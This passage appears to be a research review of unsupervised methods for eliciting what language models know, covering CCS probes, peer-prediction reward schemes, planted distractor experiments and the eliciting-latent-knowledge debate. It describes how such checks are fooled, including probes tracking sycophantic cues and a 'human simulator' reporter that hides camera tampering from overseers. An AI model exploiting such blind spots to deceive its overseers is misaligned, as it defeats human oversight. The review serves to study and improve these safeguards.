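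Other rewards rely on a different condition. *CoRE* (2026) scores each group of matching answers by its size and the affinity between its members, and derives a threshold above which a small correct group beats a larger wrong one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* rewards answers that the model's intermediate reasoning steps already point to. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, an average of 82 percent of the steps in correct responses pointed to the response's final answer, compared with 24 percent in incorrect ones. This is good evidence that correct reasoning was steadier on that test. But a model that had firmly learned a misconception could reason towards it just as steadily, and these rewards would then favour the misconception.

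### Agreement between two judges

Agreement can also come from two separate judges who label the same items. If the reward is simply 1 for a match, both judges can earn it every time by calling everything "good". Researchers who study incentives for human raters have a standard correction, which Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, describe in a version by Shnayder and colleagues. If judges 1 and 2 give item $j$ the labels $r_{1j}$ and $r_{2j}$, each receives

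$$\mathbb{1}[r_{1j}=r_{2j}]-\sum_s F_1(s)\,F_2(s),$$

where the first part is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and $F_1(s)$ and $F_2(s)$ are the frequencies with which the judges use label $s$ on other items that they did not both rate. The sum is the rate at which they would agree by chance.

Subtracting chance agreement from the rate at which two judges match is an effective way to discourage collapse. Judges who always say "good" match every time, but their chance agreement is also 1, so they score zero. Judges who toss fair coins match half the time, which equals their chance agreement, so they also average zero. To earn a positive score, the judges' labels must vary together from item to item.

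It does not determine what the labels should follow. Consider yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". Each judge reads some signal correctly with probability $a$, and given the signal, the judges' reading errors are independent. They agree when both read it correctly or both misread it, so their expected score is

$$a^2+(1-a)^2-\tfrac12=2\left(a-\tfrac12\right)^2 .$$

If each judge reports the truth with 80 percent accuracy, they agree on $0.64+0.04=0.68$ of the questions and score $0.68-0.5=0.18$. Suppose they instead report a surface cue, such as whether an answer is longer than average. The cue is present in half the items and is unrelated to the truth, but each judge reads it with 95 percent accuracy. They now agree on $0.9025+0.0025=0.905$ of the questions and score $0.905-0.5=0.405$. This is more than twice the score for reporting the truth, though their answers are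 right only half the time.

The formula also gives 0.18 when $a=0.2$, so two judges who identify the truth with 80 percent accuracy lose nothing if they both report the opposite. As with CCS, a labelling and its exact reverse get the same score.

### Which independence assumption would help

The calculation above assumes independent errors. Judges who share mistakes agree more often. If two judges are each 80 percent accurate and $c$ is the covariance between their errors, they agree on a fraction $0.68+2c$ of the questions. Judges who make exactly the same mistakes have $c=0.16$, so they always agree and score 0.5, the highest possible score on balanced questions. Two copies of one language model are presumably closer to this case than to independence. Independent errors would prevent shared mistakes from inflating the score, but they would not stop the judges from reporting the surface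 cue.

A stronger assumption would. In co-training, an older method for learning from unlabelled data, two classifiers look at different views of each example and learn to agree. McAllester (2018), in *Information Theoretic Co-Training*, explains that the classical version needs additional assumptions, such as that the two views are independent once the label is known, and that the labels are varied. Under this independence, a cue unrelated to the label cannot appear in both views. If $f$ and $g$ are the two classifiers' yes-or-no outputs, written as 1 and 0, and $T$ is the true label, then

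$$\mathrm{Cov}(f,g)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid T],\,\mathbb{E}[g\mid T]\big).$$

The chance-corrected score equals twice the covariance between the two outputs. If the outputs are independent given the truth, the score can be positive only if both depend on the truth. But two judges who read the same answer both see its length, wording and formatting, so this assumption fails for them.

McAllester faced such a shared cue in an experiment on speech. One network received a short stretch of a recording, another received a slightly later stretch, and they learned to assign matching symbols from an alphabet of 64. The objective also rewarded variety in the symbols, to discourage constant output. The symbols were supposed to capture phonetic content, but both stretches also contained the speaker's voice, so the networks could have produced matching symbols by identifying the speaker. McAllester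 therefore measured variety within each utterance, where the speaker does not change.

After training, the two networks' preferred symbols matched in 78.6 percent of cases. When McAllester translated each symbol into the speech sound it most often accompanied, the result was correct for 35.1 percent of the frames of speech, compared with about 80 percent for the best supervised methods. Always guessing the most common label would have scored only 13 percent, so the symbols had captured some phonetic information. Agreement and accuracy are on different scales here, however, and it would have been impossible to tell how much information the symbols had captured from the agreement figure alone.

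### Raters who coordinate on a cheap signal

*Peer prediction* is the theory of paying raters according to how their reports compare with those of other raters. Designers of these payment schemes want a *truthful equilibrium*, in which each rater does best by reporting honestly as long as the others do. Gao and colleagues show why this guarantee is not enough. Their main example is students who grade one another's essays. A student can judge an essay's quality by reading it carefully, which takes effort, or she can glance at its length or count its grammatical errors. If everyone else grades by length, she does best by grading by length too.

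Some mechanisms, including the chance-corrected score above, are designed to make the truthful equilibrium pay every rater at least as much as any other equilibrium. Gao and colleagues prove that when raters have more than one signal to report, no mechanism can guarantee this if it bases payment only on their reports and is designed without knowledge of how the signals are distributed. Their proof considers two signals that the mechanism could elicit, A and B, where A pays every rater at least as much as B and pays some rater more. If B is the careful judgement of quality and A is an irrelevant feature such as length, honest reports of quality pay less. If no two signals differ in this way, honesty has no advantage. In a second theorem, careful reading takes effort and glancing takes none. Even if both signals have identical statistics, every rater is worse off being honest once effort is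 counted.

These theorems show that every such mechanism has a bad case, but good cases can exist too. If raters can read the truth more reliably than anything else they have in common, reporting the truth will earn the highest chance-corrected score. In the two-judge example, they would need to read it with more than 95 percent accuracy. Whether raters can do this depends on them and the items, not on the payment rule. The reports could have the same statistics whether the signal behind them was quality or length.

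Language models in training do not weigh effort against payment as students do, but the first theorem does not involve effort. Training that raises the agreement score can move a model towards a cue for the same reason. The model may also learn a cue early if the cue is easy to learn.

### Adding trusted checks

Gao and colleagues' remedy is to compare some reports with those of trusted evaluators, such as teaching assistants. A hybrid mechanism pays for agreement with the trusted report when there is one and uses peer prediction otherwise. A simpler mechanism replaces peer prediction with a fixed payment. They prove that the simpler mechanism needs no more checks than the hybrid if, without checks or effort costs, the effortless equilibrium would pay more than the truthful one. Under mild conditions, this is true of every peer-prediction mechanism they knew of that does not require prior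 knowledge of the signals.

The two judges illustrate the difference. Suppose the trusted reports are always correct, the check also subtracts chance agreement, and reading carefully costs each judge 0.03. On a checked item, a careful judge averages $0.8-0.5=0.3$ and a judge who follows the cue averages 0. If the mechanism checks a fraction $p$ of the items and pays a fixed amount for the rest, careful reading is worthwhile once $0.3p$ exceeds 0.03, so it needs to check 10 percent. With the hybrid, the judges are better off reading carefully only if

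$$0.3p+0.18(1-p)-0.03>0.405(1-p),$$

which requires checks on about 49 percent of the items. The peer-prediction payments reward the cue so well that the checks must first make up for them.

Peer prediction can still extend the effect of a small number of checks to other raters if the raters form a hierarchy. Gao and colleagues describe a 2015 mechanism by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in layers. Trusted reports determine the top layer's payments, and peer prediction determines the payments of each lower layer. If the incentives at the top are strong enough, truthful reporting is the only equilibrium, but every student must know which layer they are in.

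All these schemes need trusted reports that are right, or at least free of systematic error, as Gao and colleagues assume. Suppose the trusted evaluators are people who share a misconception about 10 percent of the questions. A judge who always reports the truth will agree with them 90 percent of the time, while a human simulator, which predicts what people would answer, will agree every time. The checks would reward the simulator more than the truthful judge.

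In mathematics, a program can sometimes check an answer. Chen and colleagues reward the majority answer only if Lean, a system that verifies formal proofs, accepts a proof of it. When the check is inconclusive, they penalise the majority answer and give a small signal to the others. The formal statement being proved must also be a faithful translation of the original question, and most questions outside mathematics and programming have no such translation.

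## Experiments that plant a rival feature for probes to find

An experimenter can add a rival feature to the questions at random, so that it agrees with the truth on about half of them. The probe's accuracy at predicting the truth and the rival feature then shows which of the two it learned. Farquhar and colleagues ran the first controlled tests of this kind on CCS in 2023.

The experiments used three models that are now old: T5-11B, which has 11 billion parameters; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions; and Chinchilla-70B. The questions came from three of the datasets that Burns and colleagues had used. IMDb questions are about whether a film review is positive or negative, BoolQ questions are yes-or-no questions about a passage, and DBpedia questions are about the topic of a text.

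On each, they compared CCS with two label-free methods that have no consistency loss. PCA, the simpler method that Burns and colleagues had tried, picks the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most, and k-means sorts those differences into two clusters. Logistic regression, trained with labels, served as a ceiling, and a probe with random weights served as a floor. They ran every method with 50 random seeds and reported all the runs, whereas Burns and colleagues had reported only the CCS run with the lowest loss.

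### Random words

In the simplest test, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the review prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. Both texts in a contrast pair got the same word, and the word had nothing to do with the review.

On the unmodified prompts, all three label-free methods classified the reviews well from Chinchilla's activations. With "Banana" or "Shed" added to the prompts, their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means separated the two words instead. The CCS runs fell into two groups, and a substantial number separated the words perfectly. The runs used the same loss, data and model and differed only in the probe's starting weights, so the result depended on chance.

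The methods did not always learn the planted word. When Chinchilla classified topics, PCA and k-means found the correct topic, because the topic produced the most variation in the activations and the word the second most. CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the word. T5-11B's results on reviews and passages resembled Chinchilla's, but with lower accuracy. On topics, every label-free method stayed near chance although logistic regression solved the task, so a model can represent the right answer linearly but too weakly for these methods to find. The planted words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other models, though some CCS runs still learned them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning made its activations more robust.

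### How a linear probe can read the planted word

These results puzzled some readers. A probe that outputs 1 for "Shed" and 0 for "Banana" gives both texts in a pair the same output. On the symmetrised loss used in these experiments, its loss is 1 on every pair, five times the loss from outputting 0.4 for everything. Commenting on a post in which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues discuss their paper, a sceptical reader asked how training could arrive at such a probe.

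The answer in the thread was that CCS had learned a different function, which reverses its reading when the text says "negative":

| End of the text | Probe that detects "Shed" | Probe with zero loss |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Shed | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Shed | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Banana | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Banana | 0 | 1 |

The probe in the right-hand column gives opposite outputs within each pair, and its averaged answer is 1 for every "Shed" question and 0 for every "Banana" question. Theorem 1 constructs this probe, but the dispute was over whether a linear probe can compute these outputs from a model's activations.

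Let $a$ be 1 if the text says "positive" and −1 if it says "negative", and let $b$ be 1 for "Shed" and −1 for "Banana". The zero-loss probe needs a positive score when $a$ and $b$ are equal and a negative score when they differ. A weighted sum $w_1a+w_2b+c$ cannot do this. The scores of the two texts with $a=b$ add up to $2c$, and so do the scores of the two texts with $a\neq b$, so $c$ would have to be both positive and negative. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the activations contain a separate direction for the product $ab$. This product encodes the *exclusive or* (XOR) of the two features, which is true when exactly one is present.

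If the model does represent $ab$, normalisation leaves it in place. Normalising the "positive" and "negative" texts separately removes $a$, but $ab$ already averages zero among the "positive" texts because it is 1 for half of them and −1 for the other half. The two texts in a pair still differ by $2b$ along this direction, and the planted word determines the sign.

Truth has the same form. If $s$ is 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, the completed text is true when $a=s$, so its truth value is the product $as$. The reply in the thread also points out that CCS is supposed to find the XOR of the label and the sentiment, so it is hard to see how more normalisation could remove the planted XOR without also removing the intended one.

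The sceptical reader replied that it would be shocking if language models generally represented the XOR of any two features, since a model has no evident use for knowing whether exactly one of "positive" and "Banana" occurs in a text. Farquhar and colleagues had seen an XOR direction in plots they left out of the paper, but they did not claim it would always appear. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post from 2024, tested the idea on LLaMA-2-13B. Linear probes could read the XOR of features chosen because combining them had no use, such as whether a statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". The tests also covered texts that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed", which is close to the disputed case.

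The finding may not hold for every model and pair of features. In the comments, another researcher described an attempt with a different model and Amazon reviews. Probes read each feature with over 90 percent accuracy but their XOR with at most 75 percent. A probe can get 75 percent just by detecting whether at least one feature is present, because that answer matches the XOR in three of the four combinations. In the very small model Pythia-70m, probes beat 75 percent only in the last layer, at one point in training.

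The commenters offered two kinds of explanation. A model that represents $a$, $b$ and $ab$ can compute any yes-or-no function of the two features with a weighted sum, so storing the XOR may be useful before it is clear which function will be needed. Or the XOR may be a by-product of interference, because the model computes one feature slightly differently when the other is present. Both explanations suggest that XORs are usually represented more weakly than the features they combine. This would not protect a CCS probe, because normalisation has removed the plain label feature and the remaining candidates are the products $as$ and $ab$.

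### Alice's stated opinion

Real film reviews don't end with random words like "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues replaced those words with a more realistic rival, the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, gave the review, and then said that Alice thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random. It ended with "I think it is" and one of the two labels.

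On Chinchilla, all the label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the review's sentiment. This time, CCS did so on nearly every run. In a plot of the activations, the pairs formed two main groups according to Alice's opinion, and each group divided further according to sentiment. The activations encoded both, but Alice's opinion accounted for more of the variation. The results were the same at every layer of Chinchilla that the researchers checked, and broadly the same across the other datasets and models. One sentence from Alice was enough to redirect the probes on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but T5-FLAN-XXL, which is instruction-tuned, was again more resistant, and the probes shifted only when she repeated her opinion several times.

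Farquhar and colleagues warn in a footnote that the probes may have detected matching words rather than a representation of what Alice believes. This explanation is simpler and fits equally well. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once in Alice's opinion and once in the final label. A probe that detects whether these two words match gives the same output on every text as one that detects whether the statement agrees with Alice. It also passes the negation test, since exactly one text in each pair has matching words. Repeating Alice's opinion doesn't separate the two explanations, because each repetition adds another word that can match.

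The experiment shows that the probes switched from sentiment to something that tracks Alice's stated opinion. It is much weaker evidence that language models represent the beliefs of simulated characters in a form that a probe could detect instead of truth.

### Alice's implied opinion

The next experiment removed the matching words. Each prompt showed Alice classifying three texts by topic before presenting the final text. In the modified version, she gave wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, and the prompt gave her anti-capitalism as the reason. The prompt didn't state Alice's opinion about the final text, so a probe could track it only by combining the text's topic with what the prompt implied about her.

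Half the final texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues used only the other half to decide which of the probe's two outputs meant "true". Otherwise, they might have made a probe that was wrong about companies look right by swapping its outputs.

On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, while CCS performed relatively well on the other topics. A probe that had simply failed would have been inaccurate on every topic. PCA and k-means were mostly unaffected by Alice's answers and stayed accurate on companies. But the activations still formed separate clusters for company and non-company texts when plotted, so the researchers regard these two methods as vulnerable as well.

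Evidence for this effect is thin outside Chinchilla. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate on companies and other topics alike, with or without Alice's politics. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* could not reproduce the result on three other models, and reports high accuracy for ordinary CCS. In a more ambitious experiment described in their post, Farquhar and colleagues collected propositions on which a political stance goes with mistaken beliefs, and looked for probes that had learned the beliefs of people with that stance. They found only inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They suspect that the probes failed to generalise from one set of propositions to another, but could not rule out a bug or a model too weak to detect the pattern. Afterwards, the researchers were less confident that CCS can discover the beliefs of other entities, though most still put the probability at 90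 to 95 percent; one put it at 75 percent.

### Prompt wording and agreement between methods

Another experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It planted no feature and varied only the instructions. The default prompt gave a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true. The "literal" prompt added an instruction to read each question literally and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt attributed the same instruction to a Professor Smith.

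With Chinchilla, the label-free methods performed poorly on the default prompt. Both alternative prompts improved performance, especially for PCA and k-means. The literal prompt helped without mentioning a professor, so the improvement did not depend on that character. Differences between prompts were less systematic in the other models, and the methods mostly stayed at chance on T5-11B.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method which detected knowledge would not depend on such details. This is only partly convincing, because an instruction to avoid myths is relevant to whether an answer is true, and it may change what the model computes as well as what the probe finds. The instruction may lead the model to represent the correct answer instead of the one people usually give. Whether or not it does, someone who lacks the correct answers can't tell which of several reasonable prompts produces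 the accurate probe.

The remaining experiment compared the answers of CCS and PCA question by question. If two methods with accuracies $p$ and $q$ made independent errors, they would agree on a fraction $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$ of the questions. CCS and PCA agreed more often than this in every combination of model and dataset. Some extra agreement is expected, because any two classifiers that read the same activations will tend to fail on the same difficult questions. But the result fits the earlier signs that the consistency loss contributes little. Farquhar and colleagues add in their post that on Chinchilla, k-means did about as well as CCS on average, often better, and always with much less variation between runs.

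### Newer models and less artificial rivals

All of this work concerns old models and mostly artificial prompts. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1, a family of models that Meta released in 2024. They had four kinds of method:

- Prompting methods ask the model directly whether a claim is true. The most elaborate version puts the model's own earlier labels into the prompt as examples and repeats the process several times.
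- Label-free probes use CCS or PCA.
- Easy-to-hard methods train a probe with correct labels on a simple task and hope that it will carry over to a difficult one. The simple task here was to judge statements that compare two numbers.
- Combined methods mix or average the others.

The first set of tests used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Each prompt contained one correct and one incorrect solution, and a claim that Response 1 was more correct. The researchers marked one solution, chosen at random, with one of three cues. In the sycophancy test, the prompt included a professor's answer that agreed with the chosen solution. In the punctuation test, the chosen solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops. In the tense test, it was written in the past or future tense instead of the present.

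The professor reduced accuracy the most, by more than ten percentage points for most methods. Changing the punctuation shifted most methods' accuracy by no more than five points, and changing the tense shifted it by no more than two. The tests used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama.

This experiment also weakens the simplest form of the matching-words explanation. The professor gives a number, while the labels are "True" and "False", so no word in the professor's opinion matches the label. A probe could still be detecting that the professor's number appears in one of the solutions, rather than what the professor believes.

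Two further tests used features that were already in the data. LIAR contains statements by politicians and others, taken from a fact-checking website and labeled for accuracy and political stance, which are uncorrelated. Civil Comments contains reader comments from news sites, labeled for qualities such as toxicity and sexual explicitness. The researchers asked for one label in the prompt and checked which label the predictions followed.

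When the prompt asked whether a political statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the stance labels better than the accuracy labels. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers from every method except ensembles of PCA probes still matched the stance labels better. On Civil Comments, when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers from every method except repeated prompting matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the labels for sexually explicit content.

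These are the most worrying results in the study, because the prompt stated the task plainly and the rival feature was already in the data. However, the LIAR result has another possible cause. A small language model may lack the information to judge whether many of these claims are accurate, and a label-free method cannot find information the model lacks. The model can usually detect a political stance from the wording, so accuracy on stance alone doesn't show how much of the failure came from missing information and how much from an overpowering rival.

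### Does salience explain the results?

Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that the professor's opinion mattered more than punctuation because it was more salient to the model. This risks being circular, because salience can't explain why probes learn a feature if the only evidence that the feature is salient is that probes learn it.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* defines a salient feature as a direction along which the activations vary a lot, so salience can be measured without training a probe. By this definition, PCA always finds the most salient feature. That CCS does so too is an empirical claim, but a small calculation shows why it is plausible. Suppose that the two texts in a pair have normalised activations of +2 and −2 along a strong feature, and +0.5 and −0.5 along a weak one. If the probe puts a weight of 1 on the strong feature, it outputs 0.88 and 0.12,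 for a loss of 0.014. The same weight on the weak feature gives 0.62 and 0.38, for a loss of 0.14, ten times as high.

With a large enough weight, the weak feature would also reach a loss near zero. But gradient descent increases the weight on the strong feature faster, and once the outputs are close to 0 and 1, the loss drives little further learning. A probe can still learn the weak feature if its random starting weights already favour it, which would explain the divided CCS runs. The plots by Farquhar and colleagues support this explanation. On Chinchilla, the planted word produced the largest variation with film reviews, where probes found it, but only the second largest with topics, where PCA and k-means found the truth.

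### Removing a rival by normalising within clusters

If the problem is a strong feature shared by both texts in a pair, a researcher could try to remove it before training the probe. Cluster-Norm does this without requiring the researcher to identify the feature. It averages the two activations in each pair, groups pairs with similar averages, and then normalises the activations of the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each group.

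In the notation used for "Banana" and "Shed", the averaging cancels the label $a$ and the products $ab$ and $as$, because $a$ is 1 in one text of each pair and −1 in the other. It leaves the planted word $b$, so the pairs can form a "Shed" cluster and a "Banana" cluster. Inside the "Shed" cluster, $b$ is always 1, so $ab$ equals $a$ and subtracting the mean removes it. The truth $as$ remains as long as each cluster contains both favourable and unfavourable reviews.

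With Mistral-7B activations from reviews with planted words, CCS scored 53 percent under the usual normalisation and 77 percent with Cluster-Norm. PCA's score rose from 51 to 81 percent. Logistic regression with labels reached 94 percent. Cluster-Norm gives a large improvement without labels when the rival feature divides the questions into two neat groups.

The method also has a weakness, because averaging a pair preserves the review's sentiment $s$ as well as the planted word. If the pairs clustered by sentiment, then $as$ would equal $a$ or $-a$ within each cluster, and the normalisation would delete the truth. The accuracies on Mistral-7B suggest that this did not happen on a large scale in that model, but the method cannot distinguish a cluster that reflects a distraction from one that reflects the answer itself.

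Canavan and colleagues tried Cluster-Norm on the GSM8K problems with the professor's opinion and found that it did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA. A plausible reason is that the professor gives a different number for each problem, so prompts in which the professor supports Response 1 needn't look alike on average and may not form a cluster. The method's designers don't claim that it separates a model's knowledge from knowledge the model only simulates.

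### Requiring the same answer for paraphrases

A different remedy adds a requirement that truth meets and some rivals do not. The paraphrase term in VINC, EleutherAI's probe method, is one example. If $w$ is the probe's direction and $C_i^+$ and $C_i^-$ are the covariances of the activations across the paraphrases of statement $i$ and of its negation, the penalty is

$$\frac1n\sum_i w^{\top}\big(C_i^+ + C_i^-\big)\,w .$$

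A feature that changes with the wording contributes to these covariances, so the penalty steers the probe away from it. Such features would include extra punctuation and tense if the paraphrases varied them. A professor's opinion, a character's beliefs and the predicted human answer stay the same however the statement is worded, so the penalty would not steer the probe away from them.

EleutherAI used error-inducing "Bob" prompts to test whether a probe keeps tracking the truth when the model's output departs from it, but it did not plant a rival feature in the training data. Averaged over all layers, PCA, which uses neither paraphrases nor labels, scored 0.611, while VINC's best settings scored 0.648. Those settings also dropped the negation term, so the difference can't be attributed to paraphrasing alone. At the layer where the information first becomes available, almost every setting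 that rewarded variance worked equally well. EleutherAI thinks the idea may be worth trying again with more capable models, which are more likely to treat paraphrases consistently.

### Ensembles and labelled easy questions

Even if a rival is the most salient feature in the activations, the truth may be the second or tenth most salient. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 probes, whose directions were either random or the main directions of variation that PCA finds, and weighted the probes in two ways.

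Consensus weighting uses no labels. It adds probes to the ensemble one at a time, giving each a weight of 1 if its answers match the current ensemble's on more than half of the training questions, and −1 otherwise. This stops the probes from cancelling each other out, but it does not favour truth. If many probes respond to the professor's opinion, they will agree with each other and make the ensemble respond to it too.

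The alternative uses labels from the easy number comparisons. Each probe's weight grows exponentially with its AUROC on that task, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. With the study's settings, a probe that scores 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one that performs at chance. This could eliminate features that do not distinguish true from false statements about numbers.

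Ensembles of PCA probes had the clearest success. On LIAR, they were the only methods whose answers followed factual correctness instead of political stance when the prompt asked for correctness. On Civil Comments, their answers still followed toxicity. Canavan and colleagues also rescaled the probes to keep those pointing along strong features from dominating, but this lowered accuracy on the problems that included the professor's opinion.

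A mixed method trains a single probe on two objectives, the CCS loss on the hard questions and a supervised loss on the easy ones. The supervised loss penalises any feature that gives wrong answers about numbers, but it cannot penalise a feature that never occurs in the easy data. A linear probe can add a direction that follows the professor's opinion to one that identifies true comparisons. The easy statements mention no professor, so the added direction has no effect on them and the supervised loss stays low. On the hard questions, that direction can dominate the probe's output. To prevent this, the labelled data would have to include professors who are sometimes wrong, and the researcher would have to think of that beforehand.

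The mixed methods and ensembles sometimes beat the others, but none did so reliably across the tests. The study covered only probes and prompting, not methods that fine-tune the model on the labels it produces.

### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

Planted rivals are one of three challenges in the study by Canavan and colleagues. Another is that label-free methods tend to assume that about half the training claims are true, and a real collection may be far from that. In an extreme case where all the claims are false, whether a text is true depends only on whether it is labelled "true" or "false", so normalisation ought to remove the truth signal.

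On GSM8K this prediction failed when every training solution was incorrect. CCS and PCA did as well or better in that case as when half the solutions were incorrect. They did clearly worse when every solution was correct, as predicted. The researchers call the good result on all-incorrect data surprising. One possibility is that the model represents some errors as more blatant than others, a difference the simple algebra of $a$ and $s$ leaves out. That variation would remain for a probe to find after the mean is removed.

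They also assembled sequences of computer commands, some harmless and some that download and run malware, and varied the share of harmless ones in the training data. When 99 or 100 percent were harmless, no method scored above an AUROC of 0.75 except the probe trained on number comparisons instead of command sequences. That probe reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

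The last challenge mixed mathematics problems with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured what share of the total variance in the scores came from variation within the mathematics. That share would be near 100 percent for a good method and 50 percent for one that treats both kinds of claim alike. Every method without labels for the target task stayed below 60 percent, including some that ranked the mathematical solutions well.

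Among the failures, CCS had largely learned to distinguish mathematics from politics, and repeated prompting had come to label all the politically liberal answers as correct. The labels from repeated prompting are confident and consistent, and they vary from one claim to the next, so no anti-collapse term would penalize them.

### Rivals that nobody planted

In a few more cases, as in these last ones, nobody had put a cue into the text. With T5-11B, the probes in the company experiment were much more accurate on companies than on other topics even when the text left out Alice's politics. Farquhar and colleagues infer that the probes had mostly learned whether a text was about a company. In the command sequences, label-free methods did badly even when the training data were balanced. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this to salient features such as the length of the answer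 in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of their study.

The command data also contain a cue that could inflate a probe's score. A weaker model had written at least one step in 58 percent of the harmless sequences but none of the steps in the malicious ones, so a probe that recognised the weaker model's style would seem to detect malware. Reliance on a natural feature that correlates with the truth is harder to detect than reliance on a planted feature that is independent of it, because the probe can still score well.

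These examples don't show how often a rival beats the truth in ordinary use. Farquhar and colleagues put one version of their cue in half the prompts and the other version in the rest. Where one mention was too weak, they repeated it until it worked. Canavan and colleagues chose data in which they expected trouble. At the other extreme, the ordinary datasets on which CCS did well had questions with clear answers and few obvious distractions. Estimating how often a rival wins would require a representative sample of the tasks for which people want label-free methods, with correct answers withheld from the methods.

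Those answers are scarce where the methods would be most useful. Researchers who plant a cue know which examples carry it, so they can test whether a probe has found it. Someone who applies a probe to questions that no one can check has no known answers to compare with its output, and she can't test for a rival feature she hasn't thought of. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose questions all happen to begin with "What" or "Why", a pattern that a researcher could easily overlook.

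## Do models represent the truth differently from what someone else believes?

If a model represents what is true differently from what a person or character believes, a label-free method could use the difference to find the truth. If the model represents both in the same way, more consistency checks will not separate them. Researchers argued about this before CCS existed, but most experiments that address it directly are from 2026.

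### The reporter that predicts a person's answer

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record, and a planner that chooses actions whose predicted recordings look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras. The model's internal state might then contain information about the tampering, even though its predicted video looked fine.

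To extract that information, researchers would train a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. *ELK Proposal* describes the usual example, where the question is whether a diamond is safe. People answer it for situations simple enough for them to understand, and training rewards the reporter for matching their answers. A *direct translator* answers by putting the predictor's information into words. A *human simulator* extracts the predicted video and works out what a person who watched it would conclude. Both match every training answer and so minimise the training loss. Their answers differ when a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, because a person watching the video would conclude that the diamond is safe.

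Negation consistency cannot distinguish these reporters. When asked whether the diamond is safe and then whether it is gone, the simulator gives opposite answers, as the deceived person would. Checks that compare answers across many situations are harder for it to pass, because a person's beliefs about one situation may conflict with her beliefs about another. But if training also favours reporters that are simpler or faster to compute, it could still select a simulator that has one of these advantages and is only slightly less consistent.

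An anti-collapse term doesn't necessarily help either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The simulator can earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one possible world that fits the video, then answering every question as if that world were real. Its answers vary with the internal state, and they are consistent with each other because they all describe the same world.

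### Burns's case for a short list

Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, made a more hopeful case in December 2022 in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*. He argued that label-free methods scale better than those that depend on human supervision, and that they might recover beliefs that go beyond human knowledge. He hypothesized that a model represents only a few features that behave like truth, one of which is whether a statement is actually true. If so, researchers could list the candidates and use other evidence to choose between them, so CCS would not have to find the truth at the first attempt.

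Choosing from a short list of candidates takes very little information, because a well-chosen yes-or-no test can halve the list. Three tests could be enough for eight candidates. For instance, researchers could eliminate a candidate that follows popular opinion by using questions that most people got wrong until better evidence settled the matter. Fitting a probe from scratch with labels takes far more examples, and the probe may learn the labelers' habits.

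The enormous number of coherent labellings does not undermine this argument. Most of them would not help a model predict text, so there is no reason for a model to represent them.

### The reply that models represent many believers

Farquhar and colleagues disagree that the list would be short, because other people's beliefs do help a model predict text, including superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. In the post about their paper, they add that choosing could be hard even from a short list. A capable system may simulate an agent that agrees with it about everything except the question at issue, since it is useful to work out what would follow if one were wrong. Tests on other questions could not distinguish that agent's beliefs from the system's own.

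They also doubt that the model's own view has to be on the list. Some features may appear only with a particular prompt. CCS's accuracy on ordinary datasets also doesn't show whether it found the model's view or a simulated person's.

The proposed tests are also limited because people write the answer key. The tests can rule out a simulator of popular opinion, but not a simulator of the people who wrote the key.

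They tried to show that CCS can find another believer's views by searching for the beliefs of political groups, but the search failed. They list a bug, a weak model and a failure to generalise as possible explanations. They also think it likely that CCS had found no robust direction at all, and they allow that their hypothesis may have been wrong. With so many explanations still possible, the result is weak evidence against the many-believers reply, but that reply still lacks the demonstration its proponents wanted.

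### Roger's twenty probes

Farquhar and colleagues cite 2023 experiments in which Fabien Roger found several different probes with low loss and high accuracy. Roger trained a CCS probe, then trained another whose direction had to be perpendicular to the first, and continued until he had 20 mutually perpendicular probes. On UnifiedQA, a model built for answering questions, the first probe averaged about 92 percent accuracy, the second about 91, and accuracy fell only slightly over all 20. Roger concluded that CCS had no unique solution and that picking out the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits of information, far more than Burns had hoped.

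But the 20 directions may not represent the beliefs of 20 different believers. Probes that are 92 and 91 percent accurate must agree on at least 83 percent of the questions, so they could be detecting the same belief in different parts of the activations. Roger also found that subtracting a single direction, the difference between the average true and average false activation, reduced both CCS and labelled probes to chance accuracy. This suggests that the probes shared a source but doesn't prove it, because the same subtraction also left nothing for a linear classifier to use in artificial data that one commenter built with two separate predictive features.

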